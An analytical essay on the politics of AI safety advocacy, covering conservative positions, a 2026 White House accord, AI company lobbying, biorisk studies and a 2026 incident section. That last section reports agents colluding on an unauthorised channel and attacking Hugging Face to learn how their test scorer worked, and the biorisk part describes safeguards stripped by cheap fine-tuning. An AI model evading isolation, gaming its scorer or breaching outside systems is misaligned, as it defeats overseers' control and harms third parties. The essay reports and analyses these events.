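Sacks, Andreessen and Horowitz belong to the tech right, which wants rapid AI development to keep the United States ahead of China. Bannon and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson speak for populists who distrust the industry's power and worry about jobs, children and traditional values. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) reports that Bannon joined Bernie Sanders at a conference in Washington that September to demand limits on AI.

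Sanders and Bannon agree about the companies but would pursue nearly opposite foreign policies, which is an obvious weakness in their alliance. Sanders wanted an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China. A worldwide pause needs China's cooperation, but Bannon wanted to slow AI down under a national regulator and cut China off from American AI altogether.

Religious conservatives have their own reasons for concern. In May 2025 two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, urged Trump to support useful AI tools but not autonomous, smarter-than-human machines that nobody knew how to control. The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* argues on more secular grounds that people who want to conserve institutions and a way of life should be wary of rapid change whatever its source. It calls effective altruism an "internal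 boogeyman" on which the White House blames every doubt about AI.

Moore, Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed FLI's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agreed it could be safe and the public supported it. This demand was more drastic than the six-month pause, so their support is good evidence that blunt warnings don't drive away the right as a whole.

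Ball thinks people who fear an AI catastrophe are "more at home on the political right" than on the left. He told 80,000 Hours that progressive AI ethics researchers dislike technology companies too much to believe these companies are about to build something transformative. That fits Bender and Gebru's objections in 2023. Ball opposes most of the advocates' proposals, so he has no need to flatter them. But he was talking about activists and thinkers, and voters have moved the other way.

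In an AP-NORC poll from September 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In 2025, Pew had found the two parties about equally concerned, after years in which Republicans had been more concerned. The polls' questions differ, so the trend is only approximate. One possible explanation is that people are more willing to worry when the other party is in power.

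Even so, half of Republicans disagreed with their party's president. Most Republicans, like most Democrats, thought the government should keep AI under human control. They differed from Democrats mainly in caring more about economic growth and competition with China. Few Americans thought either party would handle AI better than the other.

### Trump's and Vance's answers to Amodei

Trump rejected Amodei's proposal on 14 September 2026, two days after it appeared, writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In another post, he compared the "AI Hoax" to what he called the Democrats' global warming scam, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn't* (2026). The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Before Xi Jinping's visit later that month, Trump ended an attempt to draft a global agreement,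 which he called "a globalist scheme of control".

Vance's reply was milder. According to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation*, he said AI obviously had risks and that he wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules. He said the companies' requests for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", much the same suspicion he had voiced in Paris. Days later he compared Amodei and Altman to Victor Frankenstein and mocked their supposed wish for a world government. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he added, in remarks quoted by Salon's *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (2026). If he meant this literally, he was asking more of the companies than Amodei had, but he proposed no law to make them stop.

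Other Republicans broke with Trump openly. Mike Rogers, his chosen Senate candidate in Michigan, said "we must slow down development of AI". More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Thune was working with Democrats on a bill about catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. Mike Johnson, the House speaker, still opposed a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States.

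The Irish Times reports two explanations from worried conservatives for Trump's position. Some blamed Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for crowding out other advisers. Others thought Trump feared for an economy that now depends heavily on AI. Both are guesses, but neither has much to do with how advocates described the danger.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia met Trump at the White House and signed a one-page "Accord on Super Intelligence". Microsoft's and Amazon's leaders attended but did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump* lists the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent outside evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of the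 whole system.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The signatories agreed only to meet regularly and develop standards, which governments might later write into law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord "a start" and Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

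The accord resembles the voluntary promises that Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023, and it includes the outside evaluators that Amodei had proposed two weeks earlier. Trump therefore accepted a mild version of what safety advocates wanted, after denouncing their reasons for wanting it, but gave them nothing they could enforce. He was able to present the accord as his own idea, and on the same day he ordered the government to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI". Leicht had advised advocates against merely renaming their cause, but in this case Trump renamed it for them.

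### Republicans after the midterms

Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit. Trump's own pollster, Tony Fabrizio, had warned candidates in September that unqualified support for data centers was a losing position. But criticising the industry did not reliably protect Republican candidates. Texas governor Greg Abbott had said data center developers got "the backlash they deserve", and he lost to a Democrat who campaigned on the same issue.

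In *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler credit anger at the industry with helping Democrats, but they also describe national conditions that strongly disfavored Republicans, so it is hard to tell how many seats AI decided. A few Republican winners had already moved towards regulation. Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, supported state AI rules after Leading the Future had spent more than $2 million to help him. Celeste Maloy of Utah, whom Public First backed, had introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear risks.

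Safety advocates still need four such Republicans in the Senate to reach 60 votes. To override a veto by Trump, they would need 11 in the Senate and about 31 in the House.

### What advocates could have done in 2023

The advocates could not sensibly have refused to work with the Biden administration, which was in office and willing to create an AI safety institute and require companies to report safety test results. But Republicans controlled the House in 2023, so any law would have needed their votes. From December 2023, the advocates also knew that Trump meant to cancel Biden's executive order on AI if he won.

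One realistic option was to put more effort into the Thune–Klobuchar bill. A Senate committee approved it in July 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it. The bill dealt mainly with uses of AI in areas such as critical infrastructure, so advocates would have had to ask for an amendment on frontier models. Their chances in an election year were poor, but they would have lost little by trying and would have built a relationship with John Thune, who became Senate majority leader in 2025.

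AI safety advocates could also have said publicly that rules meant to prevent catastrophes should not cover political speech. This would not have weakened safety, although it might have annoyed AI ethics researchers who wanted rules against biased outputs. If CAIS had added present harms to its 2023 statement, job losses and harm to children would have been less likely to alienate conservatives than misinformation, which many of them associated with censorship.

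Conservative staff and spokespeople would have helped too. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party activist, founded the Alliance for Secure AI only in 2025. He says some senior Trump officials, including Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, "get it". Similar groups could have begun in 2023, though Leicht's warning about astroturf is a reason for donors to have limited their support.

Probably none of this would have saved the Biden order, since Trump revoked dozens of Biden's orders on his first day back in office. But it might have made safety look less like a Democratic project to Republicans who had no strong view. The advocates erred in neglecting the right, but the error was fairly small, and it did not stop Hawley, Blackburn and Bannon from challenging the industry for their own reasons.

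## Relying on AI company leaders who called for regulation

In September 2026, Vance called the AI companies' requests for regulation a Trojan horse, repeating a suspicion that went back to 2023. That year, safety advocates had welcomed the heads of the leading companies as allies. Critics say the alliance made every safety proposal look like a scheme by big companies, and that the companies dropped their support once legislators wrote actual rules.

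### What the companies offered

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee led by Blumenthal and Hawley. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would make, Altman proposed three (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He would create an agency to license any AI work above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. He would require each model to pass specific tests before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape. He would also require audits by independent experts.

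Altman limited this offer in ways that later accounts often omit. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for systems approaching AGI, not for the models of 2023. Small companies, researchers and open-source projects would be exempt. His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), was vaguer, suggesting that the government "consider" licensing "or registration", which can be as easy as filling in a form.

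Two weeks later, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the statement on extinction. In July, seven companies made unenforceable promises to the White House that they would test models before release, involve outside experts and protect their model weights.

The advocates gained much attention and respectability from this. The law firm Pillsbury noted that senators from both parties supported a federal AI agency at the May hearing, and Blumenthal and Hawley put licensing into their framework four months later. But Congress enacted neither. Even so, CAIS would hardly have done better by asking the three executives not to sign.

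### How the support shrank

The first warning came in late May 2023, when Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, though he soon took this back. In June, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) described the company's earlier lobbying, using records obtained from the European Commission.

In September 2022, OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page paper arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk under the AI Act. The company opposed an amendment that would have put systems in that category if people could mistake their output for human work, and it wanted exceptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions. The version of the Act that Parliament approved in June 2023 left the amendment out and gave developers of large models a shorter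 list of duties. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights said of OpenAI, "They got what they asked for."

The paper is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than it looks. OpenAI wrote it eight months before Altman testified, and he never proposed a licence for anything like GPT-3. One of its requests, to let developers update a model quickly for safety reasons without waiting for officials, was sensible. Microsoft and Google lobbied for much the same result, so it is unclear how much OpenAI achieved on its own. But by June 2023 advocates could see that OpenAI's general support for regulation did not reliably predict its position on particular clauses. Daniel Leufer of Access Now complained that the company boasted of its safety measures but refused to have them made the legal minimum.

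SB 1047 was a closer test, because it resembled Altman's own list. It had a compute threshold, independent audits and an exemption for small developers, and it didn't require a licence. Yet on 21 August 2024, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Scott Wiener to oppose it. The company argued that weapons risks were a matter for federal agencies, that separate state laws would create a patchwork, and that businesses might leave California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI mentioned the safety protocols and the new board only to object that a state would be in charge of them.

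OpenAI said it would rather have federal rules. It named three bills in Congress that it supported, which would have backed the US AI Safety Institute, given researchers access to computing power and paid for AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have put a duty on the company. OpenAI also claimed to have "signed on" to Biden's executive order and described its provisions as voluntary commitments. However, no company could sign the order, and it required developers to report their safety tests.

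Instead of asking the Senate for those federal rules in May 2025, Altman said that prior government approval of models would be "disastrous", Tech Brew (2025) reported. Tech Policy Press applies the word to a milder requirement, that developers vet their own systems before release. The difference matters because in 2023 Altman had proposed government approval and told senators that OpenAI already vetted every model. Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* also quotes an account that Altman meant government approval, so that reading is more likely. Altman also suggested that the industry could work out the right standards itself, according to IAPP.

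Mowshowitz guesses that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. If so, his 2023 testimony was partly a response to a Democratic White House and a worried Senate, and advocates should have expected his position to change when they did.

### The subpoenas

By autumn 2025, OpenAI's relations with some advocates had become openly hostile. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, accused the company of using intimidation to undermine SB 53. Encode had three full-time employees, as Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*. OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode for documents in its court battle with Elon Musk. At least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI received subpoenas from it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

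OpenAI had some reason to ask questions, because Musk was suing it while running a competitor and Encode had supported his side in a court filing. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had not opposed SB 53, only submitted comments on harmonising it with other standards, and that it wanted to find conflicts of interest. But a question about Musk's money would have been enough to find them. The Decoder reports that OpenAI demanded all of the Midas Project's communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said he would gladly have answered a simple question about whether Musk funded him, and that he wished Musk did.

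The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, which Newsom had signed by the time Calvin spoke out. But they could discourage small groups from criticising the company in future, because such groups lack the money and staff to answer a broad legal demand.

### Anthropic's record

On the day OpenAI wrote to Wiener, Amodei wrote to Newsom about the bill. He said its "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but added that "we are not certain of this". The AI Now Institute calls this waffling, because Anthropic had initially opposed the bill. Wiener had weakened the bill by accepting several changes Anthropic asked for, including narrower penalties. In return, the sponsors got a lukewarm letter that didn't prevent the veto.

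Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 a year later was clearer, but it required little change from the company, which already published a safety framework. Other steps were harder. Amodei argued publicly against the proposed ban on state AI laws in June 2025, when the White House wanted it, and Anthropic later put millions of dollars into the political network that supports Public First. Anthropic has been a more reliable ally than OpenAI, but it has never had to operate under a law as strict as SB 1047, so its willingness to accept one is mostly untested.

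### Did the companies want rules that would crush their rivals?

In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the AI research group Google Brain, said that large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. That same month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. Meta gave away its models and had an obvious interest in the outcome. Still, all three men had signed the extinction statement, which made the accusation easy to believe, even about advocates who took no money from the companies.

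Regulation can help a large company because many compliance costs don't depend on a company's size. If a rule costs every developer $5 million a year, a company with $1 billion in revenue loses 0.5% of it, while a start-up with $10 million loses half. The start-up may close, leaving the large company better off. But if the rule exempts the start-up, the large company pays $5 million and gains no advantage over that rival.

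The table compares the main rules with this theory.

| Rule | Burden on a leading developer | Burden on small rivals | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk status for general-purpose systems, EU, 2022 | Strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight | The same duties, with less money to meet them | Opposed |
| Federal licensing, 2023 | A licence for the most capable models | None below the threshold | Proposed it |
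| SB 1047, 2024 | Safety plan, yearly audits, fines starting at up to 10% of compute cost | None for models below $100 million of compute | Opposed |
| Federal approval before release, 2025 | Government permission for each model | Would depend on the threshold | Called it "disastrous" |
| SB 53, 2025 | Published plan, incident reports, fines of up to $1 million | Light | Says it didn't oppose it |

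If OpenAI had wanted to crush small competitors, it should have welcomed the EU's 2022 proposal, the only proposal discussed here that would plainly have burdened them. Instead it fought the proposal alongside Microsoft and Google, which were far richer and could have afforded to comply. Perrigo reports that Microsoft and Google wanted the heaviest duties to fall on companies that use a model for high-risk purposes, which are often smaller than the model's developer. That was selfish, but the aim was to avoid regulation rather than profit from it.

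Altman's licensing plan fits Ng's theory somewhat better. He said oversight should concentrate on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own (GeekWire, 2023). This would have spared start-ups, but it could have delayed a challenger just reaching the frontier, or stopped Meta from publishing its best models while OpenAI kept selling access to its own. By May 2025 he opposed prior approval, but Axios (2025) reported that Congress by then wanted little or no regulation, so his change of mind is weak evidence against Ng's theory. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is stronger evidence against it, because that bill had a real chance of becoming law and would have burdened the same challengers.

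A looser version of the charge, that the companies shaped the rules, is harder to dismiss. They did so mainly by making the rules resemble what they were already doing. The AI Now Institute notes that most work labeled safety was voluntary and led by industry. In August 2024, for instance, OpenAI signed a testing agreement with the US AI Safety Institute eight days after opposing SB 1047. So Ng and LeCun were right to distrust the companies, but were probably wrong about what the companies wanted. Advocates could have answered the charge better by saying loudly, from June 2023 on, where the companies were lobbying against them.

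### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Some people in effective altruism had hoped to influence OpenAI from the inside. Open Philanthropy had obtained a board seat in 2017, and the board had considerable formal power. Altman told the Senate that the nonprofit fully controlled the business, that most directors were independent, and that they owed their duty to the mission, not to investors.

Six months later the board tried to use this power. On 17 November 2023 four of its six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They gave the public no examples. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, changed sides. Altman returned within five days, and two of the others, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley,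 left the board.

The board had the legal right to choose the chief executive, but it could not run the company without the employees or Microsoft's computers. The directors could have known this beforehand. Altman had described Microsoft in written testimony as the source of OpenAI's "necessary capital" and supercomputers, and many employees were about to sell shares whose value depended on the company staying intact.

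Toner and McCauley both had ties to effective altruism, and because the directors explained so little about the dismissal, many investors and journalists described it as a coup by the movement. People readily accepted this description because a jury had convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud two weeks earlier and Politico had published its story about the congressional fellows a month earlier. The description was mostly wrong about the motive. The directors complained about honesty, and a law firm that reviewed the affair for the new board blamed a breakdown of trust, not a dispute over product safety.

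Toner gave examples in 2024, including that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Had the directors offered such examples on the first day, they might still have lost, but it would have been harder to blame an ideology. A few directors made this serious error, and much of the harm fell on the wider movement, which had no say in the decision. When OpenAI opposed SB 1047 nine months after that decision, neither Toner nor McCauley was on the board to object.

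### Whether the promises of 2026 are worth more

OpenAI and Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit outside evaluators, and both signed Trump's accord. No court can enforce these promises or those of July 2023. But the circumstances are more favourable now, because the attack on Hugging Face has given OpenAI's leaders reason to fear another accident, and Amodei has proposed legal limits as well as voluntary ones.

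The companies may also want protection from lawsuits in return, as Sacks suspected. The AI Now Institute had raised a similar worry in 2025 about SB 813, a California bill that would have let developers use a safety certification as a defence in lawsuits over harm.

A company's call for regulation commits it to nothing until there is proposed legislation. Its support would be more convincing if it endorsed a particular bill with audits and real penalties, and kept endorsing it after legislators rejected some of its amendments. Its political spending should also support regulation. But OpenAI's president helped found Leading the Future two years after Altman asked for licences. Outside evaluators are a real check only if they can publish their findings without the company's permission.

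Advocates could have applied such a test in 2023, when Altman promised to send Kennedy details of the safety tests he had in mind. They could have helped the senators turn those details into a bill that summer and asked OpenAI to support it by name. If OpenAI had agreed, they would have had a much stronger ally, and if it had refused, they would have known where it stood a year before SB 1047. Advocates could apply the same test with Trahan's reworked bill if it keeps the outside audits.

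## Claims that went beyond the evidence

In July 2023, Dario Amodei told Congress that AI systems could already supply some of the harder steps in making a biological weapon, though "incompletely and unreliably". He said there was a substantial risk that they could supply all of them in two to three years unless developers added safeguards.

AI safety advocates often cited biological weapons as a catastrophe near enough to justify legislation, and some proposals to restrict open-weight models relied on this example. Critics say there was never evidence for it. They are partly right, but an unsupported claim is a less serious error than a false one, and a forecast that comes true later than predicted is less serious than either.

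### Two exercises at MIT

The most cited experiment was a one-hour exercise in a class at MIT, described in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023). Three groups of three or four people, none with graduate training in science, asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses and outlined how scientists make them. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make such viruses widely accessible as soon as scientists identified a good candidate. They called their method "a qualitative classroom exercise" and conceded that chatbots couldn't yet guide a non-expert through the whole process.

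In October 2023, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger et al.) reported on a hackathon in which 17 participants, from complete novices to graduate students in biology, pretended to be bioterrorists seeking the 1918 influenza virus. They put their requests to Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 and to a version nicknamed "Spicy", which had lost its safeguards through further training that cost about $200. Meta's version almost always refused, while Spicy nearly always tried to help. In one to three hours, nobody gathered enough information to obtain the virus, though one person came close.

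The hackathon is good evidence that safeguards can be removed once a model's weights are released. It can't show that the model was more useful than a search engine, because it had no comparison group that used only the web. The MIT class also lacked such a group. Gopal and colleagues also wrote that Spicy could guide a user to the answer in 30 minutes if the user could recognise its mistakes. One reader on the EA Forum objected that a user who can do that is already expert enough not to need Spicy.

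### How the exercises became evidence

In late 2023 a pseudonymous blogger traced the biology citations in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly. The blogger reported in *Propaganda or Science* that the citations led mainly to the MIT class and to Anthropic. Anthropic said its work with biosecurity experts had taken more than 150 hours, but it published none of the data and declined to tell Semafor more about the findings. The policy paper also cited *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), which contained no experiment and left open whether models taught such subjects better than search engines.

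The blogger proposed that anyone making this argument should have to show both that a model provides information people can't easily get elsewhere and that lack of information, rather than lack of skill or materials, stops attackers. Neither MIT exercise tested either claim.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) went beyond the evidence when it cited a paper by Soice and colleagues for the statement that ChatGPT could provide "step-by-step instructions" for creating deadly pathogens. In the class exercise the paper described, chatbots gave students links to published laboratory protocols, but the students had no time to ask for guidance through one.

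*Propaganda or Science* also pointed out that Open Philanthropy had funded CAIS, the Centre for the Governance of AI and SecureBio, where several of the MIT authors worked. The blogger suspected that Open Philanthropy had got the science it wanted. But commenters noted that it had also funded the institute behind a paper arguing that knowledge isn't the main obstacle to making a bioweapon. One commenter, who worked for an organisation funded by Open Philanthropy, knew of only one project in which it had asked for research on a particular subject. Shared worries explain the funding at least as well as a plan to deceive does.

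Defenders had a better reply about the policy paper, which stated in a footnote that it did not claim existing models were already too risky. The blogger admitted paying too little attention to this, but answered that the paper warned about models far in the future while making proposals for the present. A SecureBio employee agreed that the MIT papers didn't show any added risk from existing models, but explained that biosecurity researchers often hold back their most alarming evidence because publishing it might help an attacker. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it leaves legislators unable to check the claim. The blogger replied that people who ask for laws based on secret evidence need to be especially careful with the evidence they do publish.

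### The first studies with a comparison group

In January 2024, researchers at RAND and OpenAI published studies comparing people who had a language model and the internet with people who had only the internet. In the RAND study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 12 teams of three researchers had seven weeks to plan a biological attack on paper. Four teams used only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Experts in biology and security scored the plans from 1 to 9. The teams with a model averaged 3.30 and the others 3.52, a difference that chance could easily explain, and the experts rated none of the plans satisfactory.

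Results from three extra teams suggest that the people mattered more than the model. Two teams that knew little biology scored among the lowest despite having a model. The third, which was skilled at bypassing safeguards, scored highest, but mostly because it read scientific papers.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on five written tasks. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the biologists' version did not refuse dangerous questions. GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons, although the difference in total accuracy would have been significant without that correction. OpenAI also found that dangerous information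 was easier to find online than the company had expected, which suggests that laboratory skill is the larger obstacle.

### What a small study can miss

A result is "not significant" when chance alone could plausibly have produced it. The model may make no difference, or it may make a difference that the study was too small to detect. A rough calculation from RAND's published scores gives a 95% range for the effect of having a model, from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. The average plan scored about 3.4, so a gain of 0.8 would be worrying, and a study of 12 teams couldn't rule it out. One of the two models also refused many of the questions, so the study is even weaker evidence about open models whose safeguards users can remove.

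Yet RAND, like the advocates, went beyond its evidence when it announced that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor (quoted in Walsh 2024).

Ordinary significance tests mainly guard against false alarms. OpenAI argued that for a warning system, a missed danger could do far more harm than a false alarm. This is a good reason to take precautions while the evidence is poor, but it doesn't justify the claims made in 2023 that chatbots had already made it feasible to start a pandemic. Those claims needed evidence of an effect, and a study too small to rule out an effect can't establish one.

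### From precaution to the laboratory

By 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI were no longer waiting for proof that their models could help people make biological weapons before taking precautions. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. In June OpenAI said it expected successors to its o3 model to reach its high-risk category, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* called it unacceptable to wait for a biological incident before deciding how much protection was enough.

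Researchers still disagreed about how much AI increased the risk of biological weapons. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the available science did not support the popular fears. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that models could already guide a motivated user in developing such weapons. They relied on examples of what models would explain, which don't show how much more a model would help that user than a search engine would.

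*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest test, which took place in a real laboratory that summer. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks they worked alone on five tasks that imitated the process of building a virus, with safety training but no instruction in the methods. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off.

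Only 4 of the 77 people with a model (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without one (6.6%). The study was the largest of its kind, but so few people succeeded that it could easily have missed a real effect. If a model doubled a novice's chance of success from 5% to 10%, groups of this size would average about four successes without a model and eight with one, a difference that would not be statistically significant.

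Among the smaller results, people who had a model did better in four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. In an analysis they planned only after seeing the data, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore likely, but a very large one would fit the data poorly. Participants with a model struggled in molecular cloning, where the models often recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source.

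Developers have since made stronger claims about newer models. Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic was judging its own product, and its claim was about well-resourced groups, whereas the trial had tested novices. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the danger depends on whom the tools help most. It also quotes Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, who expects AI agents to start operating specialised biological software for their users, which no trial of 2025 chatbots could measure.

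Advocates claimed without support that the chatbots of 2023 helped attackers much more than a web search did, and the studies of early 2024 provided little evidence for it. CAIS's sentence about step-by-step instructions misreported its source. Amodei's forecast has held up better, though its three-year period ended in July 2026 without public proof that a model could supply every missing step. He had described a risk, and was referring to models without safeguards. The models in the best trial were also a year old by then, so at worst his forecast was early.

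### Half of AI researchers

In 2023, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology told audiences that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. That March, they and the historian Yuval Noah Harari repeated a version of the claim in the New York Times.

The claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In the summer of 2022 it wrote to about 4,270 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied. Different people got different questions, and only 162 answered the one behind the claim, about the chance that humans would fail to control advanced AI and that this would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 10%, so "half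 of AI researchers" meant about 81 people, as Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, pointed out. The question also covered outcomes in which humans survive but lose power for good.

A separate subset of respondents answered a broader question about extinction or disempowerment from AI by any route, and their median was 5%. Loss of control is only one of those routes, so the median for the broader question should have been at least as high as the median for the narrower one. Chance differences between the subsets may explain why it was lower, but the discrepancy also suggests that many respondents gave rough impressions, not careful estimates.

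People who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it. Suppose half of the 17% who replied gave a figure of at least 10%, but only a quarter of the other 83% would have. The share among everyone AI Impacts contacted would then be about 29% (0.17 × 50% + 0.83 × 25%).

AI Impacts ran a survey in 2016 and repeated it on a larger scale in late 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues published the 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

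| Survey | People who replied | Response rate | Median chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome | Median chance of extinction or disempowerment through loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | Not asked |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 10% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 10% |

In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. Harris and Raskin's figure was therefore close to the top of the range found by this later, much larger survey. But they stated it too confidently, and the low response rates mean nobody can yet say what half of all AI researchers think. The figure was also incomplete, because about two-thirds of the 2023 respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

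### Whether officials stopped listening

The clearest sign that exaggeration damaged the advocates' credibility would be an official who once believed them and stopped because they exaggerated. Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser who dismissed imminent AGI in 2025, comes closest, but he joined the government from Andreessen Horowitz and was hardly a former supporter. Newsom didn't accuse anyone of exaggerating when he vetoed SB 1047.

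Governments also kept AI-assisted biology on their agendas after the RAND and OpenAI results. Hong and colleagues list the White House in 2025, under Trump, among the institutions that rank AI-assisted biology as one of the most important emerging risks to study. Leicht talked to many officials, and his "boy who cried wolf" argument may still describe what some of them said in private, but these public decisions don't show it.

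The damage is easier to see among researchers and open-source developers. Many of them shared *Propaganda or Science*, and even commenters who defended the policy paper called some of the biology research biased or sloppy. Some advocates corrected themselves. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* publicised RAND's result on the EA Forum, partly because its author had passed on earlier claims in the movement's newsletter. The press was slower to add such cautions. In September, Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) complained that headlines still gave the impression that sophisticated biological weapons were within any attacker's reach.

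### The break-ins of 2026

Advocates had also warned since 2023 that people might lose control of AI systems, and critics had called this science fiction. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, began while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. METR published its findings that August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

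Anadolu Agency reported another such case at the end of that month, in which three of Anthropic's models breached three real organisations during tests that the company had set up wrongly.

Sceptics can argue that these incidents show only that the companies were careless. The agents hacked because the companies asked them to and failed to isolate them properly. METR concluded that the agents at Hugging Face were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, which is very different from seeking power or escaping permanently. Engineers contained the agents, and nobody died.

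Much of that is correct, but the agents' modest motive supports the sceptics' case less than it seems to. The usual warning was that a capable system, even one with no hatred of people, would pursue whatever goal it had by means that its makers had not intended and might not notice. Agents that attack an outside company to learn how their test is marked fit that description well. Poor isolation doesn't remove the problem either, since any plan for controlling dangerous systems depends on companies isolating them properly.

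The less likely this incident would have been if the larger warning were wrong, the more it should raise someone's confidence in that warning. Suppose a reader gave extinction from AI a 10% chance, and thought an incident like this was 90% likely if the danger is real and 45% likely if it isn't. The incident doubles the odds from 1:9 to 2:9, which is a chance of about 18%. A reader who thinks careless companies would have caused such a break-in sooner or later, whatever the long-term danger, should hardly change their estimate.
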